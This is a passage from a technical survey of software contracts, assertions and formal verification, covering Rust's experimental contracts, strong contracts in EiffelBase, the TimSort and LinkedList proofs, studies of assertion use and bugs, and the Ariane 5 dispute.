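The Rust version doesn't need Python's precondition that the total is at least zero, because `u32` already guarantees it. Rust also has a type for numbers that are never zero, which a programmer could use to replace the other precondition. No type replaces the postcondition, so the Rust version makes the same check on the leftover as the Python version. It splits the check into two parts so that the subtraction happens only if the function's result is not too large.

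### Which checks run in released software

Rust programmers normally work with a debug build, which is slow but has many checks, and give users a faster release build. Stable Rust has two kinds of assertion. `assert!` runs in both builds, while release builds omit `debug_assert!` by default. Programmers can therefore use `debug_assert!` for slow checks without slowing the release build, but those checks don't run when people use the product.

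| Check | Debug build | Release build |
|---|---|---|
| `assert!` | On | On |
| List index within bounds | On | On |
| `debug_assert!` | On | Off |
| Whole-number arithmetic doesn't overflow | On | Off |
| Standard library's checks on unsafe preconditions | On | Off |
| Experimental contracts | Off | Off |

These are the default settings, and programmers can change most of them.

The standard library's checks concern code marked "unsafe", where Rust permits operations that the compiler can't fully check. For example, the function `get_unchecked` fetches an item from a list without testing whether the index is within bounds, so the caller must make sure that it is. If it isn't, the result is undefined behaviour, which means the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does. The program may crash, corrupt other data or seem to work.

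The library contained assertions for many such preconditions, but until 2024 almost nobody ran them, because the Rust Project distributes the library as a release build. Since Rust 1.78, the checks follow the setting of the program that uses the library, so they run in ordinary debug and test builds. The Rust Project (2026) also lists among its goals for the second half of 2025 "Comprehensive niche checks", which concern values that a type forbids. For example, a true-or-false value occupies a whole byte that may contain only 0 or 1, but unsafe code can put a 7 there.

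### Rust's experimental contracts

Contracts like the one above are available only in Rust's nightly builds, which include unfinished features. The programmer has to enable the feature and then turn on the checks with a separate option, as the Rust Project's own tests do. The compiler warns that contracts are ["incomplete and may not be safe to use"]. In March 2026 the library's documentation page, *Module contracts*, still called them experimental, and there is no sign of a stable release since.

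Progress on Rust contracts has been slow. The Rust developer pnkfelix opened the official record of the work, *Tracking Issue for Contracts* (2024), in July 2024. By April 2025 the project had completed 2 of its 9 listed tasks and had not approved a full design. The remaining tasks included support for type invariants, Rust's counterpart of class invariants.

There also seems to be no study of how often Rust programmers write `assert!` or `debug_assert!`, or use contract libraries. *Property-Based Testing in the Wild!*, by Zhao, Toth and colleagues, provides data on tests written with the Rust libraries proptest and quickcheck, but property-based testing is a different practice from writing assertions or contracts.

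### Verifying the standard library

The largest body of Rust contracts with published results comes from an effort to verify the standard library, the code that comes with the language. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues) describes the work from its launch in November 2024 to early 2026. The library has about 34,000 functions, including about 7,500 unsafe ones and 3,000 safe ones that use unsafe code internally. Programmers usually record the preconditions of unsafe code only in comments. The Rust Foundation runs the effort as an open contest, with cash rewards for completing particular parts.

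The main tool, Kani, is a model checker. The programmer writes a proof harness, which resembles a test but calls the function with symbols that represent every possible input. Kani then explores every possible execution path and looks for several kinds of undefined behaviour, such as reading outside a list. If the function has a contract, Kani assumes the precondition and also checks the postcondition. It normally checks loops only up to a limited number of repetitions, and reports a failure if that limit was too low.

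Over fifteen months, contributors wrote 725 harnesses for Kani by hand, 694 of them with contracts. Growth levelled off around October 2025, when the vast majority of the library was still unverified. The researchers then built Autoharness, a tool that writes simple harnesses automatically. It produced 16,748, and Kani verified 11,970, or about 35% of the library's functions.

Only 295 of those 11,970 functions had a contract. For the rest, Kani checked for a standard list of errors that applies to any function, so nobody had to specify what each function should do. Cook and colleagues count 989 functions verified against contracts across the automatic and manual work, about 3% of the library. This count may be slightly high because it treats each of the 694 handwritten harnesses as a separate function. Their chart of handwritten contracts appears to end at 492 functions, though it leaves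 out one of the library's three parts.

A function can also pass the standard checks and still give wrong answers. A sorting routine that always returned an empty list would pass, because returning an empty list involves no undefined behaviour. But some contributors used another tool, VeriFast, to verify 19 functions of the library's linked list against contracts that describe how each operation changes the list. They had to write much more elaborate specifications and make small changes to the code, then use an additional tool to show that the changes were harmless.

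Contracts mattered most where a function depended on its caller. For example, Rust's `Duration` type stores a number of nanoseconds that must be below one billion. If Kani tries every number the field can hold, it will report failures for durations that no correct program could create. The researchers classified such failures as "needs contract" and did not count them as bugs. 622 unsafe functions passed without a contract. They may be harmless for every input or dangerous in ways Kani can't detect, and someone has to examine them to find out.

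The effort found no new memory-safety vulnerabilities. Cook and colleagues attribute this to how well Rust's developers had already tested the library, and value the proofs mainly as a guarantee. That is reasonable for the functions they verified, but the tools missed much of the difficult code. Autoharness skipped 9,635 generic functions, which work with many types of data, and nobody had completed either of the two challenges on concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once. Kani also doesn't check Rust's rules on aliasing, which limit how different references may share the same data. There were bugs to find, since the paper mentions more than 74 soundness bugs that developers reported over three years.

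Writing the specifications did expose smaller problems, including incorrect safety comments and functions that should have been marked unsafe. Random testing of 565 specialised processor operations also found two bugs, which the Rust developers fixed.

The work showed a limit of checking only at the start and end of a function. The library function `from_raw_parts` takes a memory address and a length and creates a reference to the data there. If the address is unsuitable, undefined behaviour occurs as soon as the function creates the reference, before any postcondition can run. In simple cases, a precondition on the address is enough. In others, the danger depends on a value that the function calculates partway through, so the check has to go in the middle of the code.

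## What do strong contracts cost, and what do they find?

In the main experiment on this question, strong contracts for 21 classes took about five weeks to write and doubled the number of bugs that automatic testing found. Polikarpova, Furia, Meyer and colleagues reported it in *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (2013). They tested EiffelBase, Eiffel's standard library of data structures such as lists, sets and trees. Programmers had used the library for more than 20 years, and it already had the partial contracts that are normal in Eiffel. The researchers left the code unchanged, replaced its postconditions and class invariants with strong ones, and ran the same random testing on the original and the new version, EiffelBase+.

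### Testing without expected answers

The testing tool, AutoTest, which Ciupa, Meyer and colleagues describe in *Finding Faults*, needs no handwritten tests. It creates objects, keeps them in a pool, and calls routines on objects picked at random from the pool. For numbers, it mixes random values with extreme ones, such as the largest possible integer. If a call breaks the routine's precondition, the test is invalid and AutoTest tries other inputs. Otherwise it runs the routine and logs any contract violation or other uncaught exception.

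AutoTest's only oracles are crashes and the contracts, so if a routine returns a wrong answer without crashing, the tool detects the error only if a contract rules that answer out.

### "Funold"

The routine `merge_right` shows the kind of bug a partial contract can miss. It inserts one list into another, just after the cursor's position in the receiving list. If the receiving list contains the letters of "bart" and the cursor is on the "r", inserting "one" gives "baronet". If the cursor is before the first letter of "fold", inserting "un" should give "unfold", but EiffelBase produced "funold".

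Here are the original postcondition and the strong one:

```
-- EiffelBase
ensure
    count = old count + old other.count
    index = old index

-- EiffelBase+
modify sequence
ensure
    sequence = old (sequence.front (index)
                    + other.sequence
                    + sequence.tail (index + 1))
```

The original contract checks the length of the list ("count") and the position of the cursor ("index"). "Funold" has six letters, which is four plus two, and the cursor hasn't moved, so the routine passes, as it would if it returned "xxxxxx".

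The strong postcondition specifies the whole sequence as everything up to the cursor, then the inserted list, then everything after the cursor. When the cursor is before the first letter, the first part is empty, so the only acceptable result is "unfold". AutoTest found the bug without human help once this postcondition was in place.

The "modify" line allows only the sequence to change, so the routine must not move the cursor or alter the list it is inserting. Such conditions are easy to forget. *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017) gives the example of a stack, a pile of items where a program adds new ones at the top. If the contract for adding an item mentions only the top item and the number of items, a "devious implementer" could change all the items underneath and still satisfy it.

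To write such contracts, the researchers first chose a mathematical model for each class. For a linked list, the model is a sequence of elements plus a cursor position. They then wrote each postcondition as a statement about how the model changes. A routine's contract is complete if it allows only one new state of the model for any given old state and inputs, so programmers can tell when they have written enough. The models are ordinary Eiffel code, so the computer can check the contracts at run time.

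### Twice as many bugs

Polikarpova and colleagues tested each class in each version for 30 sessions of 80 minutes, using the same random seeds for both versions. The sessions totaled 1,680 hours and ran about 87 million test cases. They counted each distinct mistake once, however many tests revealed it.

| What AutoTest found | Partial contracts | Strong contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Real faults, traceable to the faulty code | 48 | 103 |
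| Failures caused by earlier, unnoticed damage to an object | 12 | 1 |
| Mistakes in the contracts | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 75 | 104 |

The researchers found 41 of the real faults with both kinds of contract, 62 only with strong contracts and 7 only with partial ones. They reported all 110 to EiffelBase's developers, who confirmed 107 as bugs to fix.

The strong contracts missed seven faults for three reasons. The researchers had tightened 12 preconditions in the tree classes to stop programs from creating loops in a tree, and this ruled out the tests that had revealed four of the faults. Earlier failures hid two more. The last went undetected because a function in a strong contract repaired the object it was inspecting, the kind of accident Meyer had warned about in 1992.

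Most of the improvement came from postconditions. They revealed 42% of the faults in EiffelBase+, compared with 11% in EiffelBase. The extended version of the paper, *What Good Are Strong Specifications?* (2012), describes two more of these faults. One routine puts a value at a given position in an array, extending the array if necessary and filling the gap with default values. In some cases it left one element of the gap unfilled, but the original postcondition checked only the new value. In the other, two sets with the same elements counted as different if the elements were stored in a different order. The original postcondition missed this because it only required equal sets to have the same size.

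Strong contracts also identify the routine at fault more often. A set should never contain duplicates, but one EiffelBase routine could introduce them when it replaced an element. The partial invariant didn't detect them. Later, a correct routine for removing elements would remove one copy, leave the other and fail its own postcondition. With a strong invariant, AutoTest reported the routine that had created the duplicate.

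More testing would not have made up for partial contracts. In every class where the results differed, a typical session with strong contracts found more faults within 20 minutes than one with partial contracts found in the full 80 minutes.

### Five weeks of work

Writing the strong contracts took roughly one person-month, plus a person-week of preliminary testing to correct them. The ratio of specification to code rose from 0.20 to 0.46, measured in tokens, which are the individual names, numbers and symbols that make up program text.

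The strong versions had 1,819 precondition, postcondition and invariant clauses, only slightly more than the 1,796 in the original classes. They also had 289 special annotations such as "modify". Most counts of contracts, including Chalin's for Eiffel and those for Java, would therefore barely distinguish the two versions, although the strong one exposed twice as many bugs.

Polikarpova and colleagues report finding about four defects per person-day. This seems generous, because it includes the 41 faults that the existing contracts had already caught. If a month has 21 working days, the 62 new faults come to about 2.4 per person-day, which is still a good rate for a library that old.

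The strong contracts did not noticeably slow the testing. AutoTest completed 44.4 million tests with them and 42.5 million with the partial ones, although individual classes varied a lot. For a class of integer ranges, the number fell from 4.3 million with partial contracts to 0.9 million with strong ones. Checking a strong contract often means going through the entire data structure, and the researchers suggested that this did little to slow the testing because random tests mostly create small structures. A program that keeps a million items in a list could slow down badly if it ran the same checks on every call.

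### Mistakes in the contracts

Of the 75 faults that AutoTest found in the original EiffelBase, 15 (20%) were mistakes in the contracts. In an earlier study of 39 EiffelBase classes, Ciupa and colleagues found 165 faults, of which 103 (62%) were in the contracts. Missing preconditions accounted for 73 of the 103.

The difference between 20% and 62% may come partly from how the studies classified faults. Suppose a routine crashes on the largest possible integer and its precondition doesn't exclude that number. Either the precondition is incomplete or the code is wrong, depending on what the programmer intended. Ciupa and colleagues inferred the intention from comments and from how other code used the routine. Polikarpova and colleagues normally accepted the existing preconditions as the developers' decision, so they would count the same crash as a bug in the code.

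The strong contracts produced no such mistakes in the main experiment, but only after the week of preliminary testing. The researchers also wrote them cautiously. They studied the existing code and weakened any new contract that forbade something the comments and old contracts didn't clearly forbid. This avoids false alarms, but it can also permit a bug, because the contract then describes what the faulty code does instead of what someone wanted. The true number of faults may therefore be higher than 110.

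### How far the result carries

Data structures are unusually easy to specify. Everyone agrees on what a list should do, and mathematics already has sequences, sets and maps to describe such structures. A payroll system, whose correct output depends on tax law and employment contracts, has no ready-made model. Polikarpova and colleagues acknowledged that other kinds of program might be harder to specify, but suggested that programmers could still write partial models for programs such as a cash machine or a flight scheduler.

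Evidence from ordinary programs is limited. In *A fully verified container library* (2018), Polikarpova, Tschannen and Furia report spending five person-days trying to prove that four teaching programs satisfied their contracts, many of which were incomplete. Three were board games similar to Monopoly, and the fourth modelled a city's public transport. They succeeded with 84% of the 220 methods. Writing a contract for the most complicated game exposed an inconsistency in its design, because the rules for buildings contradicted a contract inherited from a simpler kind of square. As a result, they could not fully specify how a location, the building on it and the players were related.

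The researchers were also far from neutral. Meyer invented design by contract and founded Eiffel Software, whose developers confirmed the bugs, and members of the same research group had built AutoTest. These ties could hardly have produced a bug like "funold", which anyone can verify, but they may well have affected how long the contracts took to write, since few programmers could write strong contracts as quickly as people who had developed the method.

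A smaller trial in C# partly addresses this concern. A bachelor's student spent about 8 hours learning the method and 50 hours writing strong contracts for nine classes of DSA, an open-source library that had no contracts. Pex, a tool that analyzes code to choose test inputs, then found 9 faults in about 12 hours. The ratio of specification to code was 0.9, about twice that of EiffelBase+, largely because contracts in C# take more words. DSA's developers never assessed the faults. The trial shows that a student can write useful strong contracts in a week and a half, but because it had no partial contracts for comparison, it doesn't show how much better strong contracts are than weak ones.

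It is also unclear how many of the new faults mattered to users. Ciupa and colleagues took 25 faults that EiffelBase users had reported and ran AutoTest on the affected classes in ten three-minute sessions. It found 4 of the 25, including only 1 of the 18 that were in the code rather than the contracts. It missed all four infinite loops because it can't distinguish them from slow routines. These tests used the original partial contracts. Strong contracts would probably have caught more, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with them.

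### The bug in Java's sorting routine

Researchers found two bugs in Java's standard library that appear only in data structures with millions of elements. They found them while trying to prove the code correct, using contracts written in JML, a notation that hardly any ordinary Java project uses. Random tests that mostly create small data structures are unlikely to find such bugs.

The first was in TimSort, Java's default sorting routine for objects. Android, Python and other platforms have used it too, and de Gouw and de Boer estimate that the computers, phones and cloud services relying on it number well into the billions. In *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) tried to verify the Java version with a tool called KeY. Like the Rust tool Kani, KeY works with symbols in place of actual inputs, but a person guides KeY when the proof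 gets stuck.

TimSort looks for stretches of the list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the runs waiting to be merged in a small array. According to a comment in the code, each run is always longer than the next one, and longer than the next two combined. If this were true, the lengths would grow so quickly from one end of the array to the other that 40 places would be enough for any input.

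Suppose the waiting runs have lengths 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the runs of 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then checks the last three lengths and stops, because 80 is more than 45 + 30 and 45 is more than 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the rule no longer holds for the first run, and the program never checks it. For a specially arranged list of 67,108,864 elements, TimSort needs 41 places for waiting runs but has only 40, so it crashes.

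The rule itself fails much earlier, in an example whose five runs contain only 275 elements. If Java's programmers had written the rule as an executable invariant covering every waiting run, a test with a list of that shape would have exposed the bug. They wrote it as a comment instead, and they responded to an earlier bug report only by enlarging the array.

The Python and Android developers corrected how the program merges runs, while Java's developers made the array larger again. Java's repair had no machine-checked proof, and a later analysis of the algorithm found another error in it.

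De Gouw and colleagues proved a corrected version of the code, which has 505 lines, using 508 lines of specification. Most of the work took about three person-months, much of it spent finding the right specification. Two of the methods were too complex for KeY until its developers improved it. One team then proved one of these methods in 2.5 days, while another team spent about 30 days on the other, which is almost a mirror image of it. KeY completed about 99% of the proof's nearly three million steps automatically.

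The postcondition of the main sorting method was "true", which any result satisfies. The 508 lines were necessary just to prove that TimSort finishes without an exception. The proof does not guarantee that the output is in order or contains the same elements as the input, as *A bargain for mergesorts* (2024) also notes.

A later KeY proof, of a different Java sorting program, covered both properties. The complete contract for the main method took 8 lines, but the proof also required about 2,500 lines of other annotations to guide the prover through some 900 lines of code, and the project took about four person-months. A strong contract for sorting is therefore short and takes fairly little effort if one only wants to check it at runtime.

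### A list that is too long

The second bug was in LinkedList, a standard Java class for storing a sequence of items. In *Verifying OpenJDK's LinkedList using KeY*, Hiep, Maathuis and colleagues (2019) noticed that the class stores the list's size in a 32-bit integer, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If a program adds an item to a list of that size, the recorded size becomes −2,147,483,648. The items are still there, but 22 of the 25 methods in Java's general interface for lists no longer work properly. For example, the search method can report that an item is missing when it is in the list.

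Triggering the bug takes about 65 gigabytes of memory, so few programs will encounter it. But the researchers noted that attackers can use overflows like this one as a step towards a larger attack.

Hiep and colleagues wrote a version that cannot grow beyond the limit, and proved it correct. They left out some methods, including those that take another collection as input, because they had no satisfactory way to specify how an unknown collection behaves. The 328 lines of code needed 632 lines of specification, and the project took about seven person-months. They spent the first two and a half months on specification approaches they later abandoned, and about four more refining the one they chose. Whenever they changed the class invariant, nearly every proof broke. Once the specification was finished, proving all the methods took only a week or a week and a half.

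### Partial contracts, strong contracts and proof

EiffelBase2, a redesigned version of EiffelBase, allows a more direct comparison of testing and proof. Its developers wrote it with strong contracts from the beginning. Random testing against those contracts found 7 bugs in an early version, and the developers fixed them. Polikarpova, Tschannen and Furia then found 3 more while proving the entire library correct. One of these affected copying elements within a sequence when the old and new positions overlapped.

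The proof took about seven person-months, including major improvements to the verification tool, AutoProof. It required 2.7 tokens of specification for every token of code. AutoProof can now check all 378 methods in under eight minutes without human guidance, but *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* reports that the people who did the work had also built the technology.

| Project | Method | Specification per unit of code | Effort | Bugs found |
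|---|---|---|---|---|
| EiffelBase | Partial contracts, random testing | 0.20 (tokens) | None; the contracts already existed | 48 |
| EiffelBase+ | Strong contracts, random testing | 0.46 (tokens) | About 5 person-weeks | 103, including 62 new ones |
| DSA (C#) | Strong contracts, automatic testing | 0.9 (tokens) | About 50 hours | 9 |
| EiffelBase2 | Proof of full correctness | 2.7 (tokens), 1.4 (lines) | About 7 person-months | 3, after testing had found 7 |
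| TimSort | Proof that it finishes without exceptions | 1.0 (lines) | About 3 person-months, plus 32.5 days for two methods | 1 |
| LinkedList | Proof of most methods | 1.9 (lines) | About 7 person-months | 1, affecting 22 methods |

For finding bugs, strong contracts with random testing are clearly the best use of effort. The EiffelBase+ work covered about 14,000 lines per person-month, although this count includes the old contracts and repeated copies of inherited code. The EiffelBase2 proof covered about 500 lines of code per person-month, and the LinkedList proof about 47. Dividing the EiffelBase+ figure by ten to allow for the repetition still leaves about 1,400 lines, nearly three times the EiffelBase2 figure.

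However, counting bugs understates the value of proof. Polikarpova and colleagues ran 87 million tests and still could not say how many faults remained in EiffelBase. The LinkedList proof covers every permitted input to the methods it includes, so no faults remain in those methods if the specification is right and KeY is sound. This guarantee matters most when someone may be searching for an input that fails. Random testing would almost certainly never produce the 67-million-element list that crashes TimSort, but an attacker could build it.

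Proof and testing also share the work of writing specifications. Most of the seven months on LinkedList went into the specification. When de Gouw and colleagues later redid most of the TimSort proofs with a better version of KeY, they reused the specifications and needed about a week instead of three months. Hiep and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck is now specification, not verification. A faster way to write specifications would therefore help with proof at least as much as with testing.

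## Do ordinary assertions reduce bugs?

Assertions find bugs, but nobody has shown that code with more ordinary assertions has fewer bugs. In the largest C and C++ study, routines with more assertions first seemed to have slightly fewer bugs. After the researchers corrected a fault in their tool, routines with more assertions in the same projects seemed to have slightly more bugs. The gain from strong contracts in EiffelBase doesn't show that ordinary assertions reduce bugs, because most programmers write much weaker checks.

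### Bug counts from real projects

*Assessing the Relationship between Software Assertions and Code Quality* (Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Ball, 2006), an early study of commercial software, examined two Microsoft components whose developers used assertions systematically. Files with a higher density of assertions had a lower density of faults, and the difference was statistically significant. Assertions had also revealed a large percentage of the faults in the components' bug database. But two components from one company are a small sample, and their developers had already committed to assertions.

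*Assert Use in GitHub Projects* (Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues, 2015) started with the 100 most popular C and C++ projects on GitHub, including Linux and MySQL, and dropped those whose programmers had added fewer than ten assertions. The remaining 69 projects had about 35 million lines of code, and 4.6% of their routines contained assertions. The study ignored test files, where assertions serve a different purpose.

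To count bugs, the researchers searched the messages programmers write when they save a change for words such as "bug", "fix" and "defect". They then compared the number of bug fixes to each routine with the number of assertions added to it, adjusting for the lines of code added and the number of developers. Each extra assertion was associated with about 8% lower odds that a routine had needed any bug fix. Among routines with both assertions and bug fixes, each extra assertion was associated with about 1% fewer fixes, but this result was of borderline statistical significance.

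With 909,421 routines in the analysis, even a very weak link can be statistically significant. The paper reports that assertions accounted for about 1% of the variation in whether routines had bug fixes, but the figures in its table give about 0.08%. The number of developers accounted for almost 9%.

The result did not hold when the same team checked it. Casalnuovo, Devanbu and colleagues explain in *Replication of Assert Use in GitHub Projects* that their tool had often assigned changes to the wrong routine. The tool relied on a label that Git, which stores the projects' history, prints beside each change. The label gives the nearest earlier line that looks like the start of a routine. When a programmer adds a new routine, the label therefore names the one above it, and the tool counted the new routine's assertions as part of that one. New files have no label, so the first study left out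 their assertions.

A better tool raised the measured share of routines containing assertions to 7.6%, and the link with bugs changed direction. The researchers had also revised their method for recognising bug fixes, so it is unclear how much each correction contributed. They found no evidence that assertions outside tests affect defects in general.

In *Revisiting assert use in GitHub projects*, Kochhar and Lo (2017) repeated part of the original C and C++ study on 185 open-source Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation. They found that assertions were linked to fewer bugs, though less strongly than in the original study.

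| Sample | Routines analyzed | Odds of any bug fix, per extra assertion | Number of bug fixes, per extra assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 C and C++ projects, first analysis | 909,421 | 8% lower | 1% lower |
| The same projects, corrected tool | 1,689,229 | 3% higher | 5% higher |
| 185 Java projects | 1,903,098 | 3% lower | 1% lower |

The last column covers only routines with at least one assertion and one bug fix, which leaves 14,432, 52,193 and 4,201 routines respectively.

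The Java result is weaker support than it looks. Kochhar and Lo extracted the Git history with the same command as the original C and C++ study, so their data may contain the same fault. Java also disables "assert" by default, so any assertions that prevented bugs probably did so during development, or by documenting the code's assumptions for later programmers.

Both original papers also concluded that the first assertion in a routine matters more than later ones. This seems to be a misreading of the statistics. One part of the analysis models whether a routine has any bug fixes, and the other models how many it has. Both parts use the number of assertions as a predictor, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of a first assertion.

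The corrected C and C++ data do not support another apparent finding, that assertions help most where many developers work on the same routine. In those data, assertions were associated with more bug fixes whether a routine had many developers or few. The association was stronger with few developers, where assertions accounted for about 2% of the variation. The apparent finding was plausible, since assertions may help newcomers see what the code assumes, and the Java study found the same pattern.

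Soltani studied contract libraries, rather than plain assertions, in 124 Java, C++ and Python projects. Routines with more contracts had fewer bug fixes in all three languages. However, Soltani included only routines with at least one bug fix, which excluded any routine that contracts had kept free of bugs. The analysis also used the number of contracts as its only predictor, so it did not account for a routine's size or how many people had worked on it.

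### Who writes the assertions

Developers are more likely to add assertions to a routine when they have made a larger share of all the changes to it (their "ownership" of it). In the Java projects, median ownership was 50% for developers who had added assertions and 33% for those who hadn't. In the corrected C and C++ data, developers who had added assertions also had higher ownership, by about a third of a standard deviation. Unlike the link between assertions and bugs, this finding still held after the correction, and it became stronger.

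Because of code ownership, assertions could correlate with fewer bugs even if they did nothing to prevent them. A developer who knows a routine well may make fewer mistakes in it and also know enough to write assertions. The studies controlled for the number of developers, but not for how much of the work each had done or how well they understood the code.

Part of the ownership gap, though, comes from how many changes each developer makes. A developer who makes 50 changes has many more chances to add assertions than one who makes two, even if both are equally inclined to write them. The gap therefore makes this explanation plausible but doesn't show how much it matters.

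Other biases make assertions look worse than they are. The studies count bug fixes rather than bugs, so a routine looks less reliable when an assertion exposes a bug that would otherwise have gone unnoticed and a programmer fixes it. Programmers also add assertions in response to bugs. Casalnuovo and colleagues read 96 bug fixes in Linux and MySQL that included new assertions, and found that the assertion supported the fix in 48 of them. In one case, programmers fixed a routine that read past the end of a block of memory, and added an assertion to catch the problem if it returned.

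Nobody knows how large these biases are, and any of them could easily be larger than the links in the table. We therefore can't tell from the project histories whether assertions reduce bugs a little, a lot or not at all.

### Experiments with faulty programs

Experiments avoid part of this problem, because the researchers can choose who writes checks for which program. *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (1990), by Nancy Leveson, Stephen Cha, John Knight and Timothy Shimeall, describes the best known. The researchers asked 24 graduate students to write checks for an aerospace program. Each student first worked from the requirements alone, then received an existing program and added checks to it. The researchers ran the programs to see which faults the checks detected.

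They compared the checks with voting, in which several independently written versions of a program run on the same input and any disagreement signals an error. Checks and voting caught similar numbers of faults, but not the same ones. The checks exposed faults that voting had missed across a million randomly generated inputs. Voting compares only final results, while a check can test values partway through a calculation.

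The students differed greatly in their ability to write effective checks. Some checks would have caught an error if the student had put them elsewhere in the program, and many reported errors that didn't exist. Checks written from the requirements alone were also less effective than those checks combined with ones written after reading the code. This last result is inconvenient for oversight, because someone who can't follow an AI system's code can write checks only from the requirements.

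Later experiments mostly used mutations, small artificial errors like those in the Python studies. Casalnuovo and colleagues describe an experiment in which Java's built-in checks detected 11% of the errors and JML contracts detected 53% of those that remained. Kochhar and Lo cite another in which assertions detected 75–80% of errors and more detailed assertions detected a further 10%. These figures show how well carefully written assertions can work, but not how well assertions typically work in a project where the median routine has none.

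Assertions also make bugs easier to locate, because the program stops closer to the mistake. Another experiment found that adding more assertions eventually stopped helping, and that their quality mattered more than their number. This may be one reason the project studies, which only count assertions, found so little.

Only one of these experiments seems to have measured the effort of working with assertions. In it, computer science graduate students needed less effort to extend code that had assertions, but more effort to write new code with them. The programs with assertions were slightly more reliable, although the experiment was too small for a firm conclusion.

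### Which assertions caught faults

Rosenblum (1995), in *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions*, tried to identify the kinds of assertion worth writing. Rosenblum had built APP, a tool that added preconditions, postconditions and other assertions to C. After using it for five years on systems of around 10,000 to 20,000 lines, Rosenblum reviewed the faults and classified the assertions that had been most effective at finding them.

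Many of these assertions describe how a routine interacts with the rest of the program. One kind relates a routine's inputs to each other. For example, if a routine receives a piece of text and a label for it, an assertion can require any text labelled "number" to begin with a digit. Other kinds relate the result to the inputs, restrict when other code may call the routine, or list what the routine must leave unchanged.

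Assertions inside a routine often check an unstated assumption. Suppose a program handles names first, then numbers, and treats everything else as a quotation. The programmer assumes that no other kind of text can occur, so an assertion in the last branch should check that the text begins with a quotation mark. Without the assertion, the program would treat a stray symbol as a quotation and continue.

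Rosenblum also analyzed the faults in one of the systems and found that assertions could detect almost 75% of them. That is a large share, but the same person built the tool, wrote the assertions and judged the results. Some of the assertions also made up for weaknesses in C, for instance by checking that a pointer wasn't null or that a value was one of a fixed list of options. The Rust compiler enforces both in ordinary code, so assertions would probably find a smaller share of the faults in a Rust program.

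### How bugs get past assertions

Assertions can miss a bug because nobody stated the property it breaks. Rosenblum's example of a sorting contract doesn't check how often each value occurs, so for the input 3, 1, 2, 1 it accepts 1, 2, 3, 3. Rosenblum also describes the contract as ruling out duplicates in the result, which would mean rejecting the correct answer, 1, 1, 2, 3. The paper is about writing good assertions, so even careful programmers can make this mistake.

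Even when someone states the right kind of property, the check may repeat the code's mistake. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but the programmer remembers the rule as "more than $50". The code charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50, and an assertion based on the same memory passes. Rosenblum argued that an assertion can be useful even if it is as complicated as the code, because a mismatch between the two exposes a gap in the programmer's understanding. But this works only if the programmer doesn't make the same mistake in both. Language models can also copy a program's mistake into its specification.

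An assertion is no help on a path the program never takes. One MySQL bug occurred because a routine didn't handle every possible value of a setting. The programmers added the missing cases, followed by an assertion that fails if any other value arrives. If someone later adds a new value and forgets this routine, the assertion will report the omission only when a test or a user triggers it. Checks in the wrong place, like some of those in Leveson's experiment, can also miss errors, because the program may reach the check before the error has occurred.

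Finally, the check may be disabled, as it is by default for Java's `assert` and for `debug_assert!` in Rust release builds. Programmers often have good reasons to disable checks, since they take time and stopping a program may do more harm than letting it continue. But users then run the version with the fewest checks, and they will probably give it inputs that no tester tried.

### The Ariane 5 dispute

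On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into flight. An inquiry board chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to software reused from Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number no longer fitted.

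The conversion was part of a calculation that had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. It raised an exception that no code handled, and the computer shut down its guidance unit. The backup unit ran the same software and had just failed in the same way. The main flight computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and steered the rocket sharply off course.

The original developers identified seven numbers that might cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below its 80% limit and partly because they believed, correctly for Ariane 4, that these numbers could never grow too large.

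In *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane* (1997), Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Meyer described the loss of Ariane 5 as a reuse error. The routine depended on a limit that the code didn't state, and the reason for not protecting against larger values was buried in separate documents. They proposed a precondition giving the largest value the routine could accept. Engineers reusing the routine would then have seen that they had to meet this limit, and reviewers could have compared it with Ariane 5's flight path. If they hadn't, a test or a check during the flight might have caught the error. Jézéquel and Meyer acknowledged the risk of judging with hindsight, but thought that a contract would probably have prevented the crash.

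Ken Garlington, an aerospace software engineer, disputed each step of the argument in a reply, *Critique of "Put it in the contract: The lessons of Ariane"*. The developers might never have written the precondition, since they believed the number could not exceed the limit. Reviewers might not have noticed the conflict, because the specification for the reused system didn't include Ariane 5's flight path. A test reveals a violation only if it supplies a value that breaks the precondition, and the engineers never tested the system with realistic Ariane 5 data. A check during the flight would have added to the workload that the developers were trying to limit, and would have helped only if the software had a safe way to respond.

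Garlington has the stronger case on testing and the flight itself. The rocket's computer detected the error, and its response led to the loss. An executable precondition would most likely have raised another exception, and the software was designed to shut down the unit when an exception occurred. A realistic test would have revealed the problem without a contract, because the conversion would have failed in the test as it did in flight.

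Jézéquel and Meyer's argument is stronger for review. They show that the code hid an assumption its new users needed to know, and that a precondition would have put it where they were likely to look. They don't show that anyone would have written the precondition or compared it with the new flight path. In reply, Garlington gives good reasons to doubt both, but can't rule out that one engineer would have read the limit and asked how fast the new rocket would fly.

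## What did runtime verification find in open-source projects?

Runtime verification has found dozens of bugs that projects' own tests had missed, but about five out of six alarms that researchers inspected in Java projects were false. Monitors have since become much faster, but there is little sign that their alarms have become more accurate, except in one Python study that used a loose definition of a bug.

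### How a monitor works

*A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation* (Shen, Yaseen and colleagues, 2025) describes PyMOP, a monitoring tool for Python. One of PyMOP's rules illustrates the steps. It forbids a program from checking whether it may read a file before opening it, because an attacker can use the moment between the check and the opening to replace the file with a link to a different one. It is safer to open the file straight away and handle the error if the system denies access.

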